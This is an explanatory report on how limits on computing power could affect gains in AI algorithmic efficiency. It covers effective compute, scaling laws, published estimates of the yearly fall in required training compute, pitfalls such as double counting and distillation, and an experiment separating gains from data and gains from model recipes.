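# How limits on computing power affect gains in AI algorithmic efficiency

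## What effective compute is and what can limit it

Algorithmic efficiency in artificial intelligence describes how much computation a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. Over the past decade and a half, researchers have greatly reduced that amount by finding better model architectures, training procedures and training data. In an early measurement in 2020, Hernandez and Brown re-implemented 15 popular open-source models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an influential image-recognition network from 2012, had fallen 44-fold. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development, sums up their result as a doubling of "effective compute" every 16 months.

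Effective compute combines savings of this kind with hardware growth. Forecasters use it because the savings multiply the computing power that chips provide. But the savings may also depend on that computing power, because researchers find improvements by running experiments, which take compute, and some improvements help only in large training runs. If hardware growth slowed, efficiency gains might slow too.

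### What laboratories use compute for

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format AI chips handle. Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts its training data well. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. The largest training run as of 2023 took on the order of 10^25 FLOP, according to a forecasting model that Epoch AI published that year.

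Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert such counts into money with a simple formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that a run achieves. For the Nvidia H800, a common training chip, the peak is 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Denain and Wu assume a utilization of 15% to 35% for pretraining (the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict a large body of text) and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. At 25% utilization and $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 11 million chip-hours, which costs about $22 million and takes 47 days on 10,000 chips.

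That sum pays only for the final run, which produces the released model. Before that run, the laboratory uses experiment compute to try ideas at small scale, generate synthetic data and train models that it never releases. Afterwards, it uses inference compute to run the finished model for users. Denain and Wu estimated what share of the research and development (R&D) budget goes to final runs at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, whose stock-market filings disclosed their spending.

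| Company and period | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, second half of 2024 to first half of 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The sample is only three companies, and the MiniMax figure depends heavily on an uncertain estimate for one family of models, Hailuo. The shares also measure spending rather than operations. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending. Still, experiments and other preparatory work took most of the R&D spending at all three companies.

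The division between R&D and inference varies more. OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, well below its spending on R&D compute, according to press reports collected by Epoch AI. By 2025 the company divided its compute about evenly between the two, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic still uses more of its compute for R&D. It spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, of which at most 27% went to serving customers and at least about 66% to training, research and internal use. Those shares come from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* and are based partly on the outlet's own estimates.

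### How error falls as compute grows

Developers can plan large runs because a model's error falls along a fairly smooth curve as training compute rises. A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to that curve. In its simplest form it reads:

error = floor + a·C^(−α)

Here C is training compute, the floor is the error that no amount of compute removes, and a and α are constants researchers estimate from experiments. If the floor is 1, a = 1, α = 0.15 and C is measured in multiples of some starting run, the error is 2.00 at the start, 1.71 with ten times the compute, 1.50 with a hundred times and 1.35 with a thousand times. Each tenfold increase removes 29% of the remaining error above the floor, so each absolute improvement is smaller than the last. Halving the error above the floor takes about a hundred times the compute.

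The exponent in this example is realistic. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a more detailed law in 2022, with one term for the number of parameters N and another for the amount of training data D:

L = E + A·N^(−0.34) + B·D^(−0.28)

Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D. If a developer always splits a budget between parameters and data to minimise the error, both terms shrink at the same rate, and the two exponents combine into 0.34 × 0.28 ÷ (0.34 + 0.28), or about 0.15.

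For language models, "error" usually means cross-entropy loss (or log-perplexity), which measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text on average. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki reported losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model on internal code that the models had not seen in training. The compute gain implied by these losses depends heavily on the floor, which is unknown. If α is 0.15, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 corresponds to 21 times as much compute with a floor of 0.5, and 82 times as much with a floor of 0.6.

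Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. Pachocki points out that step-by-step reasoning raises capability drastically without lowering the loss. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on OpenAI's graph, although they are almost three years apart. He attributes the progress in that time almost entirely to post-training, the stages after pretraining, and to the shift to reasoning models. Loss is also hard to compare between companies. Microsoft could report a comparable value of 0.819 for its own model only because it used OpenAI's test data and the same tokenizer, which splits text into the units a model predicts.

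Many studies therefore measure capability with benchmark scores instead. But the rate of progress may then depend on which benchmark they use to define a "level of performance", as Anson Ho (2024) describes in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress*.

### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

Suppose a new training method reaches the same error as an older one with a third of the compute. Its compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is then 3. In the scaling law, the gain G multiplies the compute:

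error = floor + a·(G·C)^(−α)

The product G·C is the effective compute. It is the amount of physical compute (operations the hardware actually performs) that a developer would need to get the same result with the older method, called the reference algorithm. With the constants from the example above, the new method lowers the error at C = 1 from 2.00 to 1.85, and the old method would need C = 3 to reach 1.85.

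Researchers can measure a gain directly by training a model with and without the new method. Epoch AI published such an experiment on a version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters. The related paper, *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), reports a gain of up to 3.5-fold from several methods combined.

If the physical compute used for a training run rises 4-fold in a year while the compute needed for a fixed result falls 3-fold, effective compute rises 4 × 3 = 12-fold. Forecasters often add logarithms instead, using orders of magnitude (factors of ten, or OOMs). In this example, hardware contributes 0.60 OOMs and software 0.48, for a total of 1.08. On the example curve, a 12-fold rise reduces the error from 2.00 to 1.69.

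One easy mistake with this arithmetic is to quote effective compute without naming the reference algorithm. If the required compute falls 3-fold a year, the effective compute of a 2026 run is nine times its physical compute relative to 2024 algorithms, but three times relative to 2025 algorithms.

Another mistake is to count the same improvement in both physical compute and G. When engineers raise utilization from 25% to 35%, the same chips perform 1.4 times as many operations. Although this gain comes from software, physical compute already includes it, so G should not. The same goes for a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic, which raises the H800's peak speed about 1.5-fold in the figures that Denain and Wu use. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, Lu (2026) makes a similar distinction, reading C in the scaling law as "logical compute", the work that the model requires,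 and treating how efficiently hardware does that work as a separate matter.

Multiplying gains from successive years also assumes that they apply to the same tasks. A threefold reduction in the compute needed for programming one year and for mathematics the next does not amount to a ninefold reduction for either.

The largest assumption is that G is a single number, the same at every scale of compute. An essay in Epoch AI's Gradient Updates newsletter illustrates this with a plot of capability against training compute, in which a new method shifts the whole line to the left. The old and new lines are parallel, so small and large training runs save the same proportion of compute. If the new line is steeper, the gain grows with compute, and some of the progress that seems to come from new inventions comes from running a few older ones at larger scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress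 in AI* (2025) gives some reason to suspect this. Most of the innovations that the researchers tested had small gains that did not vary with scale. Together, these gains came to less than 10-fold, and to less than a tenth of the total improvement that the researchers extrapolated to 2 × 10^23 FLOP. This report treats G as a single number until a later section tests the assumption.

### Three meanings of a compute limit

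"Compute will hit a limit" can mean that the largest training run stops growing, that the world's total stock of AI chips stops growing, or that chips reach the physical limit of operations per joule. Each would affect efficiency gains differently.

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's trends page, updated in November 2026, because developers used more chips, ran them for longer and bought better ones. Cost, regulation or a developer's own choice could stop growth in the largest training run while other uses of compute keep growing. Something similar happened at OpenAI for one model generation. Epoch AI estimates that the final training run for GPT-5 used less compute than the one for GPT-4.5, while the company's R&D compute spending was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. A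 cap on the largest run removes the extra benefit from methods that work better at larger scale, but researchers can still run more experiments, so the search for new methods need not slow.

A halt in the growth of the total chip stock is more serious for that search, because it also limits experiments. How fast the stock grows depends on the unit used to measure it. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, relays Epoch AI's estimates. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the total stock of AI chips sold grew 2.6-fold in peak 8-bit operations and 4.6-fold in capacity to serve AI agents, which also depends on memory and on the links between chips.

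Even with a fixed stock of chips, the largest training run could keep growing for a while. If a laboratory gives half its compute to R&D and a tenth of that half to final training runs, those runs use 5% of its compute. The laboratory could double that share three times, to 40%, but it would have to take the compute from its users or its experiments. Taking it from experiments would probably reduce its future efficiency gains. A company could also rent a larger share of the world's chips, leaving less for its rivals.

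Physics limits how many operations a chip can perform per joule. The best-known bound of this type is Landauer's limit, the least energy that erasing one bit of information must dissipate. Chips that reached such a bound would stop improving in energy efficiency, but developers could still build more of them and more power stations to run them. OpenAI's power capacity grew from about 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, roughly 9.5-fold, while Epoch AI estimates that its computing capacity grew about 17-fold. Computing capacity per watt therefore rose about 1.8-fold in two years, or 1.3-fold a year. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* reports a similar figure from Pilz and colleagues, who found a 1.34-fold yearly improvement for AI supercomputers. The agreement is only weak confirmation, because Epoch AI derived OpenAI's computing capacity partly from the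 power figures. If the estimate is roughly right, most of the growth came from additional power. A halt in energy efficiency gains alone would then have slowed OpenAI's expansion without ending it, and both its experiments and its largest runs could have kept growing.

### What a forecast has to settle

A forecaster who expects any of these limits first needs to know how large the multiplier is. Published estimates of the yearly fall in required training compute range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold, according to the Gradient Updates essay from Epoch AI. The essay's guess is 10-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold.

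The multiplier may also shrink or stop growing when hardware does. In the example above, a complete halt in hardware growth cuts the yearly growth of effective compute from 12-fold to 3-fold if software progress continues unaffected. If half of the software gain, in orders of magnitude, depends on growing hardware, only 1.7-fold remains. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* argues from its small-scale experiments that hardware restrictions could slow progress but would not prevent every gain. More recent evidence comes from METR, an independent AI safety research organisation that investigated Anthropic's internal research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and METR is confident that faster scaling of training compute was not the reason.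 This is suggestive, but it does not settle what would happen in a halt, because it does not show progress without any growth in compute.

The forecasting model that Epoch AI published in 2023 includes a ceiling on further algorithmic gains, based on an internal poll. The distribution for this ceiling has a median of about 5 orders of magnitude of further improvement and an 80% interval from about 2 to 12.

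## Measuring how fast the required training compute falls

Researchers compare models that different laboratories trained at different times, with different data and budgets, to infer how much less training compute a capability needs each year. They commonly use two methods. The threshold method tracks the least compute used to reach a fixed level of performance over time. The regression method fits a formula that predicts performance from compute and release date, and calculates the yearly gain from the effect of the date.

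Both need three facts about every model: its release date, its training compute and a score that stays comparable over many years. Only the date is easy to get. Companies often keep their training compute private, and the best models reach the top of most recent benchmarks within a year or two. Epoch AI considers this shortage of good data the main reason the estimates are so uncertain.

### The threshold method

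The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a benchmark and a score on it.
2. List the models that reach the score, with their release dates and training compute.
3. Keep each model that used less compute than every earlier model on the list.
4. Fit a straight line to the base-10 logarithm of compute against date. If the line falls by s per year, the required compute falls by a factor of 10^s per year.

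With only two models, the line reduces to a simple formula:

yearly factor = (older compute ÷ newer compute)^(1 ÷ years between them)

The 44-fold fall in training compute for image recognition, given in the previous section, was measured with this method. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, set the threshold at AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of the images. For each newer architecture, they multiplied the operations per training image by the number of images in an epoch (one pass through the data) and by the number of epochs it took to match AlexNet. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 22 times fewer epochs and half as many operations per epoch, so its total was 44 times lower. Over seven years, that is a fall of about 1.7-fold a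 year.

Hernandez and Brown ran most of the models themselves, so their data were cleaner than those of most later studies. Even so, small choices affected their result. AlexNet had reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 epochs, and if its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the parameters, mattered more. When Hernandez and Brown lowered it smoothly instead of in sudden drops, the measured efficiency of many newer models rose two- to fourfold, although their final accuracy barely changed.

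The choice of threshold also affects how much of the progress seems to come from better algorithms. Early developers can reach an easy threshold with a little more compute, so algorithms seem to contribute little. But as Epoch AI points out, the old methods might need an enormous amount of compute to reach a hard threshold, in which case algorithms seem to explain almost all of the progress.

Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, applied the method to language models from 2023 to 2025. The compute estimates came mostly from Epoch AI and the scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. Scher set a threshold at every fifth point of the index and fitted a line for each. The median line fell by 1.21 orders of magnitude a year, or 16-fold. An average weighted toward the thresholds Scher trusted more fell by 1.76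 orders of magnitude a year, or 57-fold.

The individual lines varied far more than these two summaries suggest. Required compute fell 2-fold a year at 50 points and about 30,000-fold a year at 45 points. Only two models determine the line at 50. The line at 45 starts with xAI's Grok 3, which took a great deal of compute to train. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out about a week later and passed the same threshold with much less compute, by Epoch AI's estimate, but algorithms had not improved by an order of magnitude in that week. The median is the safer summary because it stayed at 16-fold when Scher removed Grok 3 and another compute-heavy model, Llama 3.1 405B, while the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold.

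Two Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba illustrate the calculation. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, where tokens are the pieces of text a model is trained on. Qwen2.5-72B has 72 billion parameters and was trained on 18 trillion tokens, which comes to 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP with 10% added for post-training. About seven and a half months later, Qwen3-30B-A3B scored higher with 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, 11 times less. At that pace, the required compute would fall by a factor of 11^(12 ÷ 7.5), or about 47, per year. But the newer model reasons step by step before it answers, and it generated about 60 million tokens on the index, compared with 8.5 million for the older one. Generating the extra tokens takes compute, which offsets part of the saving in training.

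Scher describes all these rates as "catch-up" progress, meaning how quickly developers can reproduce a capability that somebody has already shown. Followers know the goal is reachable, and they can copy published methods and train on the earlier model's output. Effective compute depends on progress at the frontier, where developers have none of this help. To measure frontier progress directly, someone would have to train a model with last year's methods at this year's scale, which developers rarely have a reason to do.

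Scher's overall estimate for catch-up progress is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 on the index in September 2025, using an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute. Scher predicted that some model would reach 65 with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP by 29 September 2026. A commenter who thought the method unreliable still forecast 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a 13-fold reduction. Scher also expected the benchmarks in the index to change, so a fair check of the prediction has to use the 2025 version.

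### The regression method

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, began with the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues from the previous section. They let the number of parameters N and the amount of training data D become more effective with time:

N_eff = N·e^(g·t) and D_eff = D·e^(h·t)

L = E + A·N_eff^(−α) + B·D_eff^(−β)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and g and h are growth rates that the researchers estimate together with the other constants. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so effective compute grows at the rate g + h, and the compute needed for a fixed loss halves every ln 2 ÷ (g + h) years.

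The data covered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, with their losses on two text collections, WikiText and Penn Treebank. The team compared about 90 versions of the formula by how well each predicted the losses of models left out of the fit. Their preferred version gave a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, the required compute falls by a factor of 2^(12/8.4), or about 2.7, each year, with an interval from 1.8 to 6.3.

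Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues also extrapolated the trend over 2014 to 2023 and estimated a 22,000-fold gain from pretraining algorithms. Physical compute grew about a million-fold in that time, so it accounted for 6.0 of the 10.3 orders of magnitude of growth in effective compute. They found no direct gain of even 10,000-fold in their data, and part of the 22,000-fold estimate may come from a few older changes whose benefit grows with scale, which a later section examines.

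Regressions of this kind cannot easily separate the effects of compute and date, because the two rise together. Newer models have both better algorithms and larger compute budgets, and the data include few old models with large budgets. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* compares the result to the Solow residual, the part of economic growth that economists attribute to productivity because extra labour and capital do not explain it. Researchers likewise estimate software progress as the improvement that compute does not explain, so if they underestimate the effect of compute, their estimate of software progress will be too high.

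Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore measured the effect of compute separately. They first combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. Then they used a simple relation:

capability = k·ln(training compute) + b

The constant k is the gain in capability from more compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. Some companies train a family of models of different sizes with the same recipe. These models share the same b, so the slope of their capability against compute gives k. Subtracting the contribution of compute from any other model's capability then gives its b.

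Across three families of Meta's Llama models, k averaged 0.168. Among models at the frontier of capability, b rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same improvement from compute alone, a developer would have to raise the natural log of compute by 0.297 ÷ 0.168 = 1.77, which means multiplying compute by e^1.77, or about 6. The compute required to reach a given capability therefore falls about 6-fold a year.

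That figure depends heavily on k, which comes from only 12 models. With the k of the Llama 2 family (0.20), the yearly fall is 4-fold, and with that of Llama 3.1 (0.12), it is 20-fold. A lower k raises the result in two ways. Compute explains less of the observed progress, so b rises faster, and the formula divides that rise by a smaller number. Ho, Denain and colleagues also estimated k from all models at once, which raised it to 0.22 and reduced the yearly fall to 2.7-fold. They expect the 2.7-fold figure to be too low, because models with more compute also tend to be newer and better designed, which inflates the apparent effect of compute.

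As a cross-check, they applied the threshold method to narrow bands of their capability scale. The estimates ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of 10-fold.

### Comparing the estimates

A 2026 Epoch AI essay by Anson Ho collects these results and is the source of the previous section's 10-fold guess. It also lists a regression by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), which found a 3-fold fall.

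| Estimate | Data and method | Yearly fall in required compute | Uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019, threshold | 1.7-fold | none given |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 231 language models, 2012–2023, regression | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 (95%) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Language models, regression | 3-fold | 2 to 40 (95%) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Three Llama families and frontier models, regression | 6-fold | about 1 to 50 |
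| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Bands of capability, threshold | 10-fold | 2 to 400 (range) |
| Scher | Language models, 2023–2025, threshold | 16-fold (median) or 57-fold (weighted) | overall view 2 to 200 (80%) |
| Epoch AI | Judgment from the literature | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80%) |

These intervals probably understate the uncertainty, since each is calculated on the assumption that its method is correct. Epoch AI reports that recalculating the 2024 regression with updated data widened the 95% interval to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold.

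The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The lower language-model estimate of 2.7-fold covers only pretraining, while the 10-fold guess also includes post-training. Anthropic has informally put post-training progress at 3-fold a year, without giving its reasoning. If the two gains multiplied, the total would be about 8-fold, which is close to 10-fold. This is only a plausibility check, because there is no good public data on post-training compute.

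Ho also supports the guess by comparing two OpenAI models. The open model gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores much higher on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Ho uses the way MMLU scores rise with compute among GPT models to estimate an improvement of 2- to 5-fold a year.

Recent publications have done little to narrow the range. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* quotes 2- to 6-fold a year from a 2024 study, and *The Closing Window* (2026) gives 3- to 60-fold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) pooled four estimates, including the 8.4-month halving time for language models and a 9-month halving time for image recognition. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated the image recognition figure in 2022, with a 95% interval from 4 to 25 months. Both of these measurements predate the rise of reasoning models.

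For a forecast of frontier progress, the catch-up rates are best read as an upper range. The rest of the evidence fits a central value between 3-fold and 10-fold a year, and the choice within that range depends mostly on whether the forecast counts post-training. Over five years, a 3-fold annual gain compounds to 243-fold, and a 10-fold annual gain compounds to 100,000-fold.

### Errors in the data and the models

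A threshold line fitted to only a few models can produce absurd rates. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute, which works out to an annual gain of 5^12, or 244 million-fold. Ho, Denain and colleagues give this example as a warning about their own cross-check. Researchers can detect such errors by removing one model at a time and refitting the line, because a jump in the slope shows that a single model was determining it.

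Parker Whitfill, a co-author of one of the regressions above, raised a deeper objection to the 2024 study. Its formula assumes that all laboratories have equally good software at any given date. If laboratories with better software also train larger models, the formula credits compute with some of the gains from software, and its estimate of software progress is too low. The estimate is too high if the largest budgets belong to laboratories with weaker software. Whitfill argues that true software progress could be as much as nine times slower than the study found. Applied to the exponential rate, that would lengthen the halving time from 8.4 months to 6.3 years, so the required compute would fall only 1.1-fold a year.

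Laboratories seem to differ by this much. In the discussion of a 2026 essay by the researcher Steven Byrnes, a commenter compared three model families on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning. Gopher, which DeepMind trained in 2021, reached the same scores as Cerebras-GPT and Pythia from 2023 with about a tenth of the compute. In a regression on date alone, the two later families would count as having the better software. Estimating k within one family avoids part of the problem, because all its models come from the same laboratory and recipe. However, the sample is much smaller, and Meta's k may not hold for other companies.

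Training aimed at benchmarks pushes the estimates up. A small model tuned to the kinds of question in a test may match an older, larger model on that test but still do worse in ordinary use. The choice of benchmarks can have a similar effect. Scher's index includes tasks that require a model to act as an agent and use tools, which hardly anyone trained models to do in 2023. Early models therefore score low on it, which makes the gains of later models look larger. Ho thinks benchmark targeting calls for only slightly more scepticism about fast progress, because models generalise to some extent.

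When a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one, which is called distillation, the measured gain in efficiency depends on whether the larger model's compute is counted. DistilBERT kept 97% of the capability of the language model BERT and took about 3% of its training compute, a 33-fold gain if only DistilBERT's compute is counted. The two models together took 1.03 times the compute of BERT, so the first developer to reach this capability saved nothing. Leaving out the larger model is reasonable when measuring catch-up progress, since that model already exists, but it has to be included when measuring frontier progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded models that they knew to be distilled, and putting them back changed the estimate only from 6-fold to 5-fold. This is weak evidence that distillation has little effect on the estimate, because companies often do not disclose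 that they used it.

Most compute databases also count only pretraining. Suppose a new model matches an old one with a quarter of the pretraining compute, but its developer then uses the same amount again for post-training. The recorded gain would be 4-fold, although the true gain is only 2-fold. Scher believes that post-training took less than 10% of the pretraining compute for most models in the sample, which would make the error negligible, but names Grok 4 as an exception. The error grows as developers use more compute to train models to reason. Leaving out post-training altogether, as the 2024 regression did, instead makes a forecast understate progress, because it omits the gains from post-training.

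### Prices and double counting

Figures on the falling price of AI are easier to find than figures on training compute, and forecasters sometimes use one in place of the other. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) measured the cost of running a model to reach a given benchmark score. Between April 2024 and November 2025, that price fell 5- to 10-fold a year for the cheapest models at each score. They then looked only at open-weight models, which any company can host, to reduce the effect of changes in profit margins. After they divided out the fall in hardware prices, about 1.3-fold a year, the price still fell roughly 3-fold a year.

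Prices per token fall even faster. The median decline in Scher's data was 37-fold a year, but newer models write many more tokens per answer, so the price of an answer falls more slowly than the price per token.

The 3-fold figure is close to the 2.7-fold fall in pretraining compute, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* treats the match as agreement between measurements of training and of running models. But training compute and running costs can easily diverge. A developer who halves a model's parameters and trains it on four times as much data doubles the training compute and roughly halves the cost of each token. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, attributes most of the price decline to distillation, which would make the similar numbers a coincidence. As the largest models improve, developers can distil them into better small ones,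 so small models pass scores that used to require large ones.

Byrnes also doubts a widely quoted figure from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who guessed in 2025 that the current rate of progress was about 4-fold a year. Amodei wrote that his team's 2020 paper had implied about 1.68-fold a year, which corresponds to Hernandez and Brown's 16-month doubling. But he added that the older figure left out "efficiency and hardware", and his examples of progress include running a model more efficiently on its chips.

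Byrnes suspects that the double counting described in the previous section for utilization and number formats occurs here. It can happen even when utilization does not rise overall. Suppose a company buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and utilization drops from 60% to 40%. If its engineers restore utilization to 60%, they may count this as a 1.5-fold software gain, although an estimate of physical compute that assumes a constant 60% already includes that gain.

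Figures that a commenter gathered for Byrnes's post fit this account. Utilization was 30% in a 2019 test on a single chip, 46% for Google's PaLM in 2022 and about 40% for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024. Engineers apparently worked hard to keep utilization from falling as the clusters grew, which is valuable but doesn't increase the multiplier.

It is uncertain how far this explains Amodei's number. A four-fold gain every year for seven years would compound to about 16,000-fold, and Byrnes finds even 3,000-fold implausible. He estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 total about 10-fold, excluding the transformer architecture and a correction to how developers balance model size and data. Several commenters replied that Amodei was describing the current rate and may believe that progress used to be slower. Byrnes says he has no experience training language models. Amodei's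 figure is best treated as an informed guess with an unclear definition, and a forecaster needs to decide whether to count utilization under algorithms or hardware before multiplying the figure by hardware growth.

### Worked example: GPT-2 for $73

OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours. At $8 per chip-hour, the run cost about $43,000. Seven years later nanochat, a small open-source project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, matched GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks after three hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips, for $73. The cost fell by a factor of 589, or roughly 600. Byrnes suggests how that total might break down:

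| Source of the saving | Factor over seven years | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | Trend of 30% more FLOP per dollar each year |
| Better learning algorithm | 5 | Guess |
| Optimization for the hardware | 2.5 | Guess |
| Better training data | 8 | Guess |
| Product | 600 | |

The factors multiply to the total (6 × 5 × 2.5 × 8 = 600). The hardware factor also agrees with its source, since 1.3^7 is 6.3, although that trend describes chips in general and may not fit these two machines. The match with the total is not evidence for the other three factors, because Byrnes chose them knowing what their product had to be, and 4 × 5 × 5 would fit equally well. The factor for data is plausible because nanochat learned from carefully selected educational text, while OpenAI had used pages linked from Reddit. The next section covers how much of the improvement comes from data in general.

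The yearly rate depends on which factors a forecaster includes:

- All four give 600^(1/7), or 2.5-fold a year. This is the fall in cost.
- Without hardware, 100 remains, or 1.9-fold a year.
- Without hardware and optimization, 40 remains, or 1.7-fold a year. This is the compute-equivalent gain, if the optimizations made the chips run faster without reducing the number of operations.

The 2.5-fold fall in cost includes hardware improvement, so treating it all as software progress and multiplying it by a 1.3-fold yearly improvement in hardware would count the hardware twice. Over seven years, this error would make the forecast too high by a factor of about six.

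Counting operations would test the split better than comparing prices. Eight H100 chips, each with a peak 16-bit speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, perform about 3.4 × 10^19 FLOP in three hours at 40% utilization. If algorithms and data together saved a factor of 40, training GPT-2 must have taken about 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP. If the actual figure is far from that, at least one of the guesses, or the assumed utilization, is wrong.

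## Separating gains from data and gains from models

In the previous section's breakdown of the GPT-2 saving, a factor of 8 came from data and a factor of 5 from learning algorithms, but both figures were guesses. A forecaster who expects computing power to stop growing needs more reliable estimates, because that limit would affect the two kinds of gain differently.

Searching for better data is cheap, because a laboratory can train small models on two collections of text and keep the collection that gives the better model. By the cost formula in the first section, a run of 10^19 FLOP costs about $22, a millionth of the cost of a 10^25 FLOP run. This work could continue long after the supply of chips stopped growing. But developers take most of their text from the web, and once they have found the best part of that fixed stock, further filtering gains them little.

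### Seven model recipes and seven text collections

AI podcast host Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author Han published an experiment in September 2026 that measures gains from data and gains from models separately. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published model recipe (choices such as the architecture, optimizer and learning-rate schedule) and one public text collection. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, a fully open model from the research institute Ai2. The oldest collection, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, comes from scrapes of the whole web, which its makers filtered with a classifier trained to predict what text improves a model.

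Patel and Han trained combinations of recipe and text with five compute budgets between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP. At each budget they tried several model sizes to find the best balance between parameters and tokens. Loss would not have been a fair way to compare models that had learned from different text, so they used OLMES, a suite of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. They then calculated each compute-equivalent gain in four steps:

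1. Plot the OLMES score against training compute for the 2019 version and for a newer one.
2. Take the score that the 2019 version reaches at a given budget.
3. Find the smallest budget at which the newer version reaches the same score.
4. Divide the first budget by the second.

For example, if a model needs 10^19 FLOP with the 2019 text and 8.3 × 10^17 FLOP with the 2025 text, the gain from data is a factor of 12.

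| What changes from 2019 to 2025 | Total gain | Gain per year (one standard deviation) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text collection | 12.0-fold | 1.51-fold (1.45 to 1.57) |
| Model recipe | 3.7-fold | 1.24-fold (1.19 to 1.29) |
| Both together | about 15-fold | 1.57-fold (1.49 to 1.65) |

The gain from data is 3.24 times the gain from models. Because the gains multiply, their shares of the progress should be compared in orders of magnitude. Data contributed 1.08 and models 0.57, so data accounts for about two thirds of the progress. Comparing the raw gains would overstate its share as three quarters.

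Multiplying the two separate gains would give 44-fold, three times the measured joint gain. This is surprising, because Patel and Han also found that the two kinds of improvement are largely independent. They scored all 49 combinations at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP and fitted a simple formula:

score = average + effect of the recipe + effect of the text

Adding separate effects for the recipe and the training text explains 88% of the variance in the scores, so a better recipe adds roughly the same number of points whichever text the model learns from. If scores rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, the compute gains from the two would multiply. The measured combined gain is 1.57-fold a year, while the product of the separate yearly gains is 1.88-fold. The curves may bend, or noise may account for some of the gap, since each combination of recipe and text had only one training run.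 The measured figure is therefore safer for a combined forecast.

Even so, 1.57-fold is far below the 3- to 10-fold range from the previous section. Patel and Han note that their models may be too small to benefit from many innovations, including those that help with long texts. Their method also excludes efficiency gains in running a model, and they gave every model the same tokenizer. Because they tuned little besides the peak learning rate, they think the uncertainty about the model gains is larger than their error bars show. They did not test synthetic text or material written by experts, and most of their datasets are selected from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

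The results also depend on the choice of test. The Pile, a collection of 22 sources that include patents, program code and medical papers, did much worse than OpenWebText. Patel and Han suspect that such material helps little with general multiple-choice questions in English, and they expect coding tests to give very different multipliers.

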